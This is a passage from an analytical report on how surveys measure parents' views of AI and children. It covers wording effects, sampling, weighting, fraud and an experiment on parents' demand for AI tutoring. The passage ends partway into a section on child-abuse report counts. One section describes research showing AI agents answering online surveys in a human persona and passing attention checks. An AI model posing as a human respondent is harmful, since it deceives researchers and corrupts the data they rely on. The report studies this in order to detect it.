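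Support for AI in schools depends on which use a survey asks about. "AI" can cover a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay, a program that gives easier sums to a struggling child, and a tool that a teacher uses to draft a letter home. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026) found support ranging from 12% to 63% for different uses among 2,006 registered voters surveyed in July 2026. The annual PDK poll, which questioned a random sample of 1,005 American adults in June 2025, found 49% support for teachers preparing lesson plans with AI and 38% for students preparing homework with it (Education Week, 2025). Neither sample consisted only of parents, but there is no reason to think that parents see every use alike.

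A parent asked for one answer about "AI in schools" must pick one of these uses or average them, and the pollster can't tell which. EdChoice's 60% and the institute's 75% may partly reflect what parents pictured. "Use in classrooms" may suggest a teacher in charge, while "the introduction of AI into schools" may suggest something imposed from outside.

The wording of questions about teaching also affects the answers. Support for lessons about AI is unlikely to have risen from 40% in July to 85% in September. "AI literacy" is jargon, and a course in it would take time from another subject, whereas "AI safety" sounds like road safety, which few people oppose. Child Trends asked only how schools should teach responsible AI use, so parents who opposed such lessons had to reject the question's premise.

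### Rating and ranking

Most poll questions about AI and children ask parents to rate each of several worries or policies. Parents can call all of them important, and many do. A ranking question has them choose between the items or put them in order.

Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared ranking and rating in 1985, using a 1980 national survey about the qualities adults think most desirable in a child. A random part of the sample ranked qualities such as honesty and good manners, and another part rated them. The average order was much the same, but the relationships between the answers differed because people who rate everything highly make unrelated qualities appear related. A pollster who wants only a rough order of parents' concerns can therefore use either method, as long as the ratings are far enough apart.

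In the May poll, parents' ratings of chatbot laws were not far apart. Echelon asked whether the law should require generative AI chatbots to do each of five things:

- alert parents if their child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour (90% said it should)
- show minors a warning before sensitive content (89%)
- let parents limit the topics a chatbot can discuss (84%)
- let parents see their child's conversations (83%)
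- require a parent's permission before a minor can use it (81%)

The National Parents Union calls this a consensus, and reports that support for its core guardrails ran between 78% and 92% in every group of parents it looked at. Much of this agreement is probably real. But the questions gave parents little reason to say no, because they didn't mention the possible drawbacks of a rule. For example, a teenager who knows her mother can read her chats may stop asking about sex or self-harm. A legislator with time for only one bill also can't tell from a nine-point spread which rule parents would want first.

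Parents agreed much less when Echelon asked them to judge federal policy on several dangers to children. The last column of the table below leaves out parents who were unsure.

| Federal policy on | Goes too far (%) | About right (%) | Doesn't do enough (%) | Unsure (%) | Not enough, among those with a view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 10 | 29 | 54 | 7 | 58 |
| Guns | 11 | 31 | 51 | 7 | 55 |
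| Social media | 9 | 38 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| AI | 9 | 39 | 38 | 14 | 44 |
| The internet in general | 8 | 48 | 35 | 9 | 38 |

These are still ratings, but a shared scale with a middle answer makes it possible to compare the dangers. AI ranked fourth of five, with or without the parents who were unsure. The results are also somewhat inconsistent with the enthusiasm for chatbot laws. At least 29% of parents must have said both that federal AI policy is about right and that the law should require alerts to parents (39 + 90 − 100). Some may have assumed that such a law already exists. Others may have thought the idea sounded sensible without having felt a need for it before.

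Parents can seem to care much more about AI when they rate its importance than when they name their biggest concern. In the foundation's July survey, 78% said a school's approach to AI was at least somewhat important when choosing a school, but only 4% named AI in education as their biggest concern for the coming school year. More parents named school safety (38%), academic progress (16%) or bullying (12%).

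Advocates for regulation will quote the 78% and opponents the 4%, but both figures are easy to misuse. The 78% includes parents who answered "somewhat important," which is a low bar. The 4% comes from a question that let parents name only one biggest concern, so the other 96% may also worry about AI, and some of the 8% who named their child's mental health may have had chatbots in mind. That question was also about the school year, so it probably missed worries about AI companions that children talk to at home.

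### A checklist for reading a poll

- Find the full question, with its answer options and any introduction that parents read first. If the pollster hasn't published them, treat the percentage as a rough guide.
- Check who answered. A figure for "parents" may come only from those who gave a particular answer to the question before.
- Compare the verbs in the headline with those in the question. Teaching AI, using it, focusing on it and banning it are different things.
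- Ask which product or use parents probably had in mind, and whether children or teachers would be using it.
- Look for a middle option and an "unsure" option. If both are missing, some of the support and some of the opposition is weaker than it looks.
- Imagine the opposite proposal in equally attractive words, and consider how many of the same parents would have agreed to that.
- Before using a figure to set priorities, look for a question that had parents choose between AI and other problems.
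- Look for a second poll with different wording. If the two disagree by 20 points or more, quote both.

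## Whose views do the surveys capture?

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading result if the parents who answer it differ from those who don't. How much they differ depends on how the pollster looked for parents, and pollsters' methods vary widely.

### How parents get into a survey

Elena, the invented mother, would have to be selected by chance twice to appear in Pew's survey of parents of teenagers. Pew used KnowledgePanel, a probability panel run by the polling company Ipsos. This means that Ipsos picks households at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, the US Postal Service's file of addresses. If Ipsos picked Elena's address and she agreed to join, it would supply internet access and a device if she had none. She would mention her daughter in a general profile, and Ipsos might later select her for a survey of parents. McClain and colleagues offered the questions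 in English and Spanish.

Joining an opt-in panel is much easier, because members volunteer, usually online and for payment. Echelon found the parents for the National Parents Union's May 2026 poll through the Cint/Lucid exchange, a marketplace that pools volunteers from many sources. It set quotas for gender, age, race and education, with a target number for groups such as fathers without degrees. The survey's introduction described it as being about "current issues" and mentioned neither AI nor the group paying for it. This was a good decision because it gave parents with strong views on AI no special reason to take part.

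Academic researchers with small budgets often recruit parents by sharing a survey link. Akoglu and Simsek (2026), in *Parents' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services*, reached 71 Turkish parents through messaging apps. The first page explained the study's purpose, so parents with no interest in AI could close it. The researchers chose the sample size to detect relationships between parents' characteristics and their anxiety, for which 68 people were enough, but it is far too small to show what share of Turkish parents hold a particular view.

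*Structuring the AI-enabled home learning environment* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 567 usable responses from parents in China who volunteered, 89% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. That share is far higher than among Chinese parents generally, so the study provides little evidence about families with less education.

### What weighting can repair

No survey gets exactly the right mix of people, so pollsters count some answers more heavily than others. Pew interviewed 968 mothers and 490 fathers, so fathers made up only 34% of the sample. If fathers are really 45% of parents, as in the National Parents Union's weighted figures, each father's answer should count about 1.3 times (45 ÷ 34) and each mother's about 0.8 times (55 ÷ 66). Among fathers, 33% would accept casual conversation with a chatbot, compared with 24% of mothers, so this adjustment would raise the overall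 share from 27% to 28%.

Ipsos weighted its sample by many characteristics at once, including race, income, education, region and language. But weighting can't represent groups who are missing altogether, because there are no responses to weight. It also assumes that the people who took part resemble people with the same characteristics who didn't. If the only fathers without degrees on a panel are keen on technology, counting each of them twice corrects their share of the sample but also gives their enthusiasm more weight.

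Some people on opt-in panels lie about their age or ethnicity. If the sample has too few people from the group they claim to belong to, weighting increases their influence on the results.

### Two margins of error

The margin of error shows how far a random sample's result is likely to fall from the true figure by chance. For a share *p* among *n* people, at the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is

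margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √(design effect)

Pollsters normally set *p* at 0.5, which gives the largest margin of error. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design multiply an estimate's variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

| | Pew, autumn 2025 | National Parents Union, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents interviewed | 1,458 | 1,527 |
| Margin for a simple random sample | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
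| Margin reported | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Design effect | about 1.65 | about 1.16 |
| Simple random sample with the same margin | about 880 parents | about 1,320 parents |

The design effect is the square of the ratio of the reported margin to the simple one. For Pew this is (3.3 ÷ 2.57)², or about 1.65.

Pew's margin of error is larger partly because Ipsos invited extra Black and Hispanic parents so that Pew could report their views separately. These two groups made up 52% of those interviewed, so Ipsos had to reduce their weight in the overall figures, which raises the variance. Even with the extra invitations, the margin for the 295 Black parents was 7.6 points. Echelon used quotas to get roughly the right mix of parents, so it needed less weighting.

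The National Parents Union's margin is smaller, but it doesn't measure the main risk in an opt-in sample, which is that volunteers differ from other parents. The formula assumes that participants were randomly selected, and these parents weren't. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The National Parents Union is fairly open about this, explaining that Echelon calculated the margin as if the sample were random and that other errors could affect the results.

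### How accurate are opt-in samples?

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure the error directly. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test in summer 2021 of three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 American adults. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared them with government data on 28 subjects, such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6.

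A simple random sample of 5,000 people has a margin of error of only 1.4 points, so chance does not explain the opt-in error, and a larger sample would not have removed it. The errors were largest for adults under 30 (11.2 points) and Hispanic adults (10.8 points). The probability panels also had errors that weighting did not fix. All three overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join panels are also more likely to vote.

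Random selection doesn't help much if most people decline. Only 8% of the households that Ipsos approached joined KnowledgePanel, about a third of those were still active, and 45% of the parents invited from the panel completed Pew's survey, for an overall response rate of 1.2%. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that researchers should stop treating probability sampling as a guarantee of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both probability and nonprobability samples. Pew has an interest too, since it runs one of the three probability panels that did well in its own test.

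According to *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded in 2013 that opt-in samples had often performed well in election polls but that the evidence was less clear on other subjects.

Pew's test covered factual questions and adults in general, rather than parents. No government record shows how worried parents are about chatbots, so nobody can check a poll of concern in the same way. As a rough guide, though, an error of about six points would change some conclusions but not others. In the National Parents Union's May poll, the 90% who wanted chatbots to alert parents would still be a large majority, but the 22% who thought AI was mostly good for their child might not really outnumber the 18% who thought it mostly bad.

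### False answers

Some people who take opt-in surveys answer at random, or lie, to collect a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports on a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources. Among other trap questions, Pew asked whether they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, 10% said they had visited the space station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions.

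These respondents tend to say yes to everything, perhaps because a yes often qualifies them for a paid survey. This is a particular problem for polls of parents, since anyone can claim to have a child. Echelon partly guarded against it by listing several age groups without revealing which one it wanted, but a person who ticked every box would still have qualified. The parents Pew surveyed had reported having teenagers in an earlier profile, when they had no particular reason to invent them.

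False yes answers distort estimates of rare things most. In Mercer's survey, 7% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions. If 7% of a sample of parents said yes to everything, a toy bought by 2% of the other parents would appear to have been bought by 9% of the sample. Support for a law backed by 80% of the other parents would appear to be only slightly higher, at 81%. Opt-in polls are therefore better evidence of broad support for a rule than of how many families own an AI toy.

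Pollsters try to remove bogus respondents, with mixed success. Echelon dropped anyone who answered more than a third of the questions in less than a third of the typical time, but Mercer reports that speed checks miss most of them. Pew's unusual trap questions worked much better, cutting the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised the share to 12%, because many honest people had refused to give their address and some dishonest ones supplied details that matched.

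Parents of teenagers are also a fairly small group, so panel companies have more trouble finding them. In *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), the research organisation NORC, at the University of Chicago, reported an estimated fraud rate of 15% to 30% in market research. Companies often verify only their core panel members, and NORC notes that they go outside that panel to fill quotas for small groups. A poll of parents of 13-year-olds could therefore contain more false answers than a poll of all adults by the same company.

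### AI systems that answer surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, 2025), Westwood showed that an AI system could complete whole surveys in a consistent human persona and pass nearly all the usual attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which *PNAS* rejected, objected that passing checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. It also noted that Westwood had not released the code. One co-author works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. Prolific paid for a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according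 to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood replied that outsiders could not check these figures because Prolific had not shared its detection tool.

The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They published their materials and first tried their tests on 211 people in person, of whom only 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. At Cint Theorem, run by the company behind the exchange that Echelon used, 9 of 76 respondents failed (11.8%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. Some of those nine may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, rather than AI agents.

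Such failures matter more for polls about AI than for most others. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. If the same people or programs took a poll of parents, the results might make parents look more relaxed about AI than they are. Nobody seems to have tested this on a sample of parents.

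Surveys with links that anyone can open are the most exposed to fraud. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that received 32 responses in three weeks and had 2,334 by the fourth, most of which the researchers suspected AI had written. A fraudster can't flood a probability panel like this. Each member has a single account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, as Pew Research Center explained in May 2026. Members could still ask a chatbot for their answers, but they would earn little by doing so.

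Ordinary people also use chatbots to help answer surveys. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Chatbot use probably affects parents' written comments more than their tick-box answers, because ticking a box takes less effort than pasting the question into a chatbot.

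### Who is missing

The National Parents Union's poll of parents excluded many families. Echelon turned away parents whose children attended private school or were homeschooled, and parents whose children didn't live with them at least part of the time. It asked its questions only in English, which excluded parents who speak mainly Spanish, although they could have taken part in Pew's survey. Parents who speak only Vietnamese couldn't have taken part in either survey.

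Excluding private school parents is reasonable for a group concerned with public schools, but the results shouldn't be generalized to all American parents. Parents who home-school, for instance, may do so partly to control what technology their children use.

Some surveys underrepresent fathers. Count on Mothers surveyed none, and 63% of the parents in Akoglu and Simsek's study were mothers. In Pew's data, mothers were less willing than fathers to accept several uses of chatbots, so a sample with too many mothers could make parents look more cautious than they are.

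Other surveys include people who aren't parents, such as the other relatives in the USC Center for Applied Research in Education's sample. A grandmother who is raising a child may well be the right person to ask, but an older brother probably has less say over the child's phone. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), by contrast, may have left out some parents. It surveyed educators and parents and put each person who was both into only one group, so any parent it counted as an educator was missing from the parents' results.

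Most national polls of parents about AI come from the United States and Britain, with a few from France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The studies from China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia were not national polls, and large surveys of parents in Africa, South Asia and Latin America seem scarce. A regulator in Nigeria or Brazil who used the existing polls would be relying on the views of parents in richer countries. Those polls could miss major local concerns, as Saudi parents' worries about religion and family honour show.

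### Do sponsors change the results?

Many polls of parents come from organisations with something to gain, but a sponsor's type does not reliably predict how openly it reports its methods.

| | Pew (research centre) | National Parents Union (advocacy group) | IBM (technology company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question wording | In full | In full | Printed below the charts |
| Source of the parents | KnowledgePanel | Cint/Lucid exchange | "Online" |
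| Characteristics used in weighting | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Response rate | 1.2% | None given | None given |

Morning Consult's poll for IBM has a margin of error of 3 points for 1,029 parents. That is about what the standard formula gives before any adjustment for weighting, and readers can't tell whether the parents came from an opt-in panel. The National Parents Union published much more about its polls, even though it campaigns on the issues they cover. The National School Choice Awareness Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies were less open, since neither gave the full wording of its question about AI in schools.

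National statistical agencies seem to have asked parents little about AI. They mainly contribute the census data that pollsters use to weight their results. Ipsos and Echelon both relied on US Census Bureau surveys, so polls by rival campaigners often depend on the same official figures.

Research suggests that sponsors can affect survey results in two ways, one of which is by influencing who replies. In an experiment published in 2012, Robert Groves and colleagues sent a questionnaire to known supporters of March of Dimes, an American charity for mothers and babies, and to other people. Some copies named the charity as the sponsor and others the University of Michigan. Supporters were more likely to reply, especially when the charity was the named sponsor, and this biased answers on subjects related to the charity. Echelon avoided this problem by not naming its client, but a campaign group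 that emails a survey to its own members can't avoid it.

Sponsors also choose which results to release. Polls that American election campaigns publish tend to favour the sponsor's candidate by several points, partly because campaigns keep bad results to themselves. No study seems to have measured any similar bias in polls of parents about AI. The National Parents Union did publish its finding of majority support for a chatbot ban, which it probably would have left out if it were hiding unwelcome results.

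## What happens when parents are given evidence?

When researchers warned parents that AI may weaken children's learning, the parents became more pessimistic about AI and more of them wanted it out of schools. The warning did much less to reduce what they would give up to get AI for their own child. These results come from *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, *PNAS*, July 2026), for which a team of economists ran eight experiments with parents of 13- to 18-year-olds on the survey platform Prolific. The two main experiments involved 1,992 parents, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

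### Measuring what AI is worth to a parent

Parents can easily exaggerate when a pollster asks what they would pay for something, because they don't have to pay it. Bursztyn and colleagues instead had parents make a choice with real money. They offered a $60, three-month subscription to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's chatbot, for the teenager's schoolwork. Each parent stated the largest cash bonus they would give up for it, and a computer then drew a bonus at random. If the parent's figure was higher than the bonus, the parent got the subscription. Otherwise the parent got the cash.

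Under these rules, parents can't gain by misstating what the subscription is worth to them, because their figure determines only whether they get the subscription or cash, not how much cash. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to Elena, the hypothetical mother. If she writes $40 and the computer draws $30, she gets the subscription when she could have had $30. If she writes $10 and the computer draws $15, she gets $15 instead of the subscription she values at $25.

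*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers carried out the choices of one parent in 100 and tested whether parents understood the system by asking them to pick the true statement about it from three. Only 49.9% did, and the researchers excluded the rest. Someone with no idea would pass this test a third of the time, so as many as half of those who passed may have guessed. Their figures still have some value, since a mother can know what a subscription is worth to her without following the rules of the draw. But the case for trusting the figures rests partly on parents knowing that it was in their interest to answer honestly.

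### What the warning changed

In the main experiment, run in spring 2025, 993 American parents first guessed how much a semester of access to AI had changed high school students' scores on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without AI. Parents earned a dollar if their guess was within two points of the right answer. On average, they thought scores had gone up.

All the parents then read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. A randomly chosen 482 of them also read that a field experiment had found a "nearly 20% decline" in quantitative reasoning when students were later tested without AI, perhaps because they had relied on it too much. (The field experiment, in Turkey, had found a 17% decline.)

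| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief about AI's effect on thinking skills | Improves them | Weakens them |
| Average value of the subscription | $22.88 | $22.52 |
| Would prefer that no student use AI | 44% | 57% |

The warning lowered parents' guesses about AI's effect by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, was 37 points, so parents disagreed a great deal. The researchers measured beliefs after the warning with a question about critical thinking among university students, so parents had applied a warning about one skill to another.

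The value parents put on the subscription fell by 36 cents, a change that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83, so the experiment could have missed a drop in demand of up to about 11%.

Support for keeping AI from students did rise, by 13 points. The question was whether parents would prefer that "no student was allowed to use AI tools" and that students learned as they did before. A parent could say yes out of nostalgia without wanting schools to enforce a ban, so the 57% figure measures preference for education without AI and only loosely measures policy support.

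### What other families do

Each parent valued the subscription four times, assuming that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers added $1.83 to the subscription's value. Among parents who had not read the warning, the value rose by more than 60%, from roughly $17 when 20% of teenagers used AI to $28 when 80% did.

Even $28 is less than half the retail price, so the average parent in the study would not have bought the subscription. Most already had free chatbots and were valuing only the extra use that a paid plan allows. The scenarios accounted for about 5% of the variation in parents' valuations, far less than differences between the parents themselves.

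The researchers asked 458 parents to explain why their own teenager used AI when they preferred that no student use it. These parents made up roughly nine in ten of all those who preferred no AI. About 20% gave reasons that the researchers classed as social pressure, such as not wanting a son to fall behind, and no other type of answer was more common. Others allowed AI only under supervision or outside schoolwork, or said they couldn't control their teenager's use.

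Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20% as a minimum, since people don't always write down all their reasons. But the figure could also be too high. The category included parents who thought a teenager should know how to use AI because it is so common, and some of them may have been thinking about jobs rather than classmates.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing one option whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone chose the other option. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Elena's daughter and a classmate compete for grades, and each family decides whether to subscribe to an AI tool. Having the child ahead adds 4 points to a family's result, and having her behind subtracts 6. Using AI subtracts another 3, for the skills the child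 fails to develop. Elena's result comes first in each cell.

| | Classmate's family doesn't subscribe | Classmate's family subscribes |
|---|---|---|
| **Elena doesn't subscribe** | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| **Elena subscribes** | 1, −6 | −3, −3 |

If the other family doesn't subscribe, Elena gets 1 by subscribing (4 − 3) and 0 by not subscribing. If the other family does, she gets −3 by subscribing and −6 by not subscribing. Subscribing is better for her either way, and the same is true for the other family, so both end up at −3 when they would have had 0 if neither had subscribed. Elena can therefore buy the subscription and sincerely support a school ban. The example also reproduces the effect of other families, because subscribing improves Elena's result by 1 point when the classmate has no AI and by 3 points when the classmate has it.

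The effect of the warning is harder to explain. Suppose it convinces Elena that the harm from lost skills is 3.5 points rather than 3. She still subscribes, and a ban is now worth more to her, as the researchers predicted. But the most she would pay should fall by half a point, and in the main experiment the amount parents would pay hardly changed. The researchers' formal model allows for this by assuming that a child's skills are more valuable when other children are skilled too. If every child's skills decline, each child's own loss matters a little less, which could cancel out the direct effect of the warning. That may be right, but the model would have been equally compatible with a fall in demand.

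Some parents may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. In a smaller experiment with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if none of the classmates did. In the table, that would be like valuing a lead over the classmate at 2 points instead of 4. Elena would then lose a point by subscribing alone (2 − 3), so she wouldn't subscribe first, but she would if the classmate did. Parents like these could keep a voluntary pledge as long as they trusted each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, every family would be tempted to break the pledge, so only an enforced rule would work.

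Bursztyn and colleagues suggest remedies including agreements among parents to opt out and schools adopting structured AI tools for everyone, but they did not test either. Their argument for collective action applies only to parents who would prefer a world without AI in education. Among parents who had not read the warning, a minority did. A family that expects AI to improve its child's learning would lose from a ban.

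### Other explanations for the peer effect

Parents might value AI more when other teenagers use it because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. If so, higher use should also make them less likely to support a ban. In the experiment with 200 parents, those who imagined that 80% of teenagers used AI were about as likely to want a ban as those who imagined 20%. In a larger experiment, researchers told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. This changed parents' estimates of teenage use by 15 points but did not clearly change their rating of Claude Pro or their support for a ban.

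The results don't support another possible explanation, that parents consider AI literacy more important for their child's future when everyone else is learning to use AI. The 674 parents rated AI literacy about equally important in both groups. They rated critical thinking slightly more important when they believed more teenagers used AI, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

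These tests make the rival explanations less likely but don't rule them out. An 11-point drop in support for a ban among 200 parents, or a 10-point drop among 674, would have been indistinguishable from chance. The tests also don't show which kind of social pressure is at work. A mother may pay more because she fears for her son's grades, or because he will complain that all his friends have it.

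Parents may also have given rising figures because the survey showed them four rising percentages. To check, the researchers showed 186 parents only one scenario each. Those who read that 20% of teenagers used AI valued the subscription at $17.98 on average, and those who read 80% valued it at $26.02. That is 45% more, so the effect is real but probably somewhat smaller than the main experiment suggests.

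### Warnings that did reduce demand

The second main experiment, with 999 parents, was almost the same as the first but left out the sentence about AI improving writing. This time the warning cut the average value parents placed on the subscription by $4.22, or about 19%, from $22.49. It also weakened the influence of other families. Each 10-point rise in other teenagers' use of AI added $2.09 to the value among parents who had not read the warning, and $1.41 among those who had. The warning lowered the value by only about $2 when 20% of other teenagers used AI, but by about $6 when 80% did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that peer pressure makes parents ignore bad news.

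In the *PNAS* paper, the researchers call the warning's effect on demand in the second experiment "somewhat larger", which understates it. They attribute the difference to parents being less anxious about falling behind when nobody has just reminded them of AI's benefits. This is plausible, but that experiment also included British and Canadian parents, so the missing sentence about benefits may not be the only cause. When the main experiment was later repeated with 410 parents, each of whom saw one scenario, the warning again had almost no effect on demand. Most parents hear about AI's risks but also hear about its benefits from companies and schools, so the version with both messages may be closer to real life.

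A stronger warning also reduced demand. The researchers added a summary of a policy report that drew on many studies and concluded that, on the current path, the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. Parents then valued the subscription less on average, but they still valued it more when more teenagers used AI. So evidence can lower demand if it is strong enough, or if parents don't hear good news along with it.

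Parents' views also depend on the kind of AI. A group of 202 parents answered questions about either Khanmigo, a tutoring program, or Photomath, which solves maths problems for the student. Parents would pay more for both when more teenagers used them, but 56% wanted to ban maths solvers and 39% wanted to ban the tutor. Because only about 100 parents judged each product, the real gap could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points.

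Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that structured tutors may offer a way out of the race, but Estonia's experience suggests that children may not accept them. Its AI Leap programme launched in autumn 2025 and gave students a guided learning app the following January. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) reports that students complained about how many questions the app asked and switched to other tools when they disliked its answers. It argues that general chatbots reached children first and are now hard to displace. Khanmigo launched in March 2023, but at first only for American adults.

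### How far the results apply

The parents in these experiments were English-speaking volunteers who take online surveys, and nearly all their families already used AI. In the main experiment, 94.5% said their teenager used AI tools at least rarely, while only 51% of parents in Pew's national survey later that year said their teenager used chatbots. The questions were worded differently, but not differently enough to explain the gap. Only 5.9% of the parents in the experiment were Hispanic. Families who don't use AI might react more strongly to a warning because they have less to give up, or they might not care what classmates do.

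The design of the hypothetical scenarios weakened parents' incentive to answer carefully. The researchers promised to use whichever scenario was closest to the real rate of teenage use in the parent's area. In their own data, that rate was above 70% almost everywhere, so they would nearly always use the 80% answer. A parent who guessed this could have written anything for 20% without affecting the result. But parents thought all four scenarios fairly likely, so probably few guessed it.

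The basic warning drew on one field experiment in one school subject, and it concerned a general chatbot without safeguards. Parents gave their answers in the same survey where they read the warning, so nobody knows whether their new belief lasted. The warning covered the least dreadful of the five groups of harm. If the theory of dread risk is right, a parent who reads about a suicide linked to a chatbot might refuse a free subscription, whatever other families do. No experiment seems to have tested this.

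### Other experiments on parents

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) comes closest to an experiment on emotional support. In the study, 284 American parents and their 11- to 15-year-olds read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored his or her ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, and promised "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

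| Preferred chatbot | Parents (%) | Children (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| Neutral | 28.8 | 13.8 |
| Both equally | 17.8 | 19.4 |

Parents were more cautious than their children, but most still chose the chatbot that behaved like a friend. This is surprising because only 18% of the parents surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot. Perhaps parents find "emotional support" worrying in the abstract but harmless when they read an example, such as a kind reply about a bad day at school.

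There are other possible reasons. The percentages leave out 16 parents who wanted neither chatbot and 3 who weren't sure. Half of the parents had used AI companion apps themselves, so they were not typical. Kim and colleagues describe the question once as asking which chatbot parents preferred for their child and once as asking which they would use themselves. Parents choosing for themselves might well accept a warmth they wouldn't want for a 12-year-old.

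The parents also did not learn about any risk. On average, the children who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one. Telling a random half of parents this before they chose would have shown whether evidence changes their preference.

Guilt may also affect parents' choices. *Demystifying the mist* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in China using imagined scenarios. Participants, not all of whom were parents, felt guiltier about having an AI service teach a child than about a parent doing so. They also valued the AI service less and were less willing to recommend it. Guilt therefore works against the pressure to keep up with other families. But conformity made people more willing to recommend AI services, which fits the American results.

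Several other studies use scenarios but aren't experiments, because all the parents in each study saw the same material. In 2026, Oh and colleagues interviewed 10 parents on Zoom about AI in children's pretend play. They described the idea, then showed each parent two storyboards of borderline situations and asked for their reactions. All but one of the parents had a graduate or professional degree. Nine feared that a child's attachment to AI could weaken relationships with people, while seven thought AI could make life easier for parents. One called it better than putting on YouTube. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons parents give, but they can't show whether a storyboard changed anyone's mind.

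The same is true of *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which is based on interviews with 24 parents about examples of chatbot conversations. Many parents objected when a chatbot took a child's question literally without finding out why the child was asking. Some considered an accurate answer unsafe if the child was unlikely to understand it. An experiment could test these reactions by varying one feature of the reply at a time.

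Researchers often use conjoint experiments to measure how much each feature of a product matters to people. Participants choose between pairs of products whose features vary at random. There seems to be no conjoint experiment on parents' views of AI risks to children. Such an experiment could show, for example, whether parents would give up a chatbot's memory of past conversations in exchange for alerts about self-harm.

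There also seem to be no experiments on whether a risk label on a chatbot or an AI toy changes what parents buy, or on how news stories about AI harm affect parents. The University of Zurich's experiment with warnings of an AI apocalypse and Carnegie Mellon's with chatbot failures both involved adults in general. Such experiments would not be difficult to run with parents. For example, Williams-Ceci, Grose and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized experiment with 246 parents on two ways to discourage them from posting inappropriate content about their children online.

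## What do the data on actual harm show?

No organisation counts how many children AI has harmed. Charities count reports and images of sexual abuse, courts hear individual cases about suicide, regulators fine companies over data, and economists test AI in schools. Before using any of these figures, it helps to ask who counted, what each unit represents, what total to compare it with, and whether AI was the cause.

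### Reports of sexual exploitation in the United States

The most quoted figures come from the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs it. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they become aware of. Companies sent more than 99% of the 21.3 million reports received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

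NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives more than 1.5 million for 2025, an apparent 22-fold rise in a year. But 1.1 million of those came from Amazon AI Services, the account through which Amazon reports suspected abuse images it finds in AI training data. These Amazon reports contained no information that police could act on.

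These figures are counts of reports, not of images or children. One report can include many files, and many reports can concern the same image. A report can be linked to AI because someone generated an abuse image or tried to, or because an engineer found an old photograph in a training set. NCMEC divides the reports that didn't come from Amazon as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
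|---|---|
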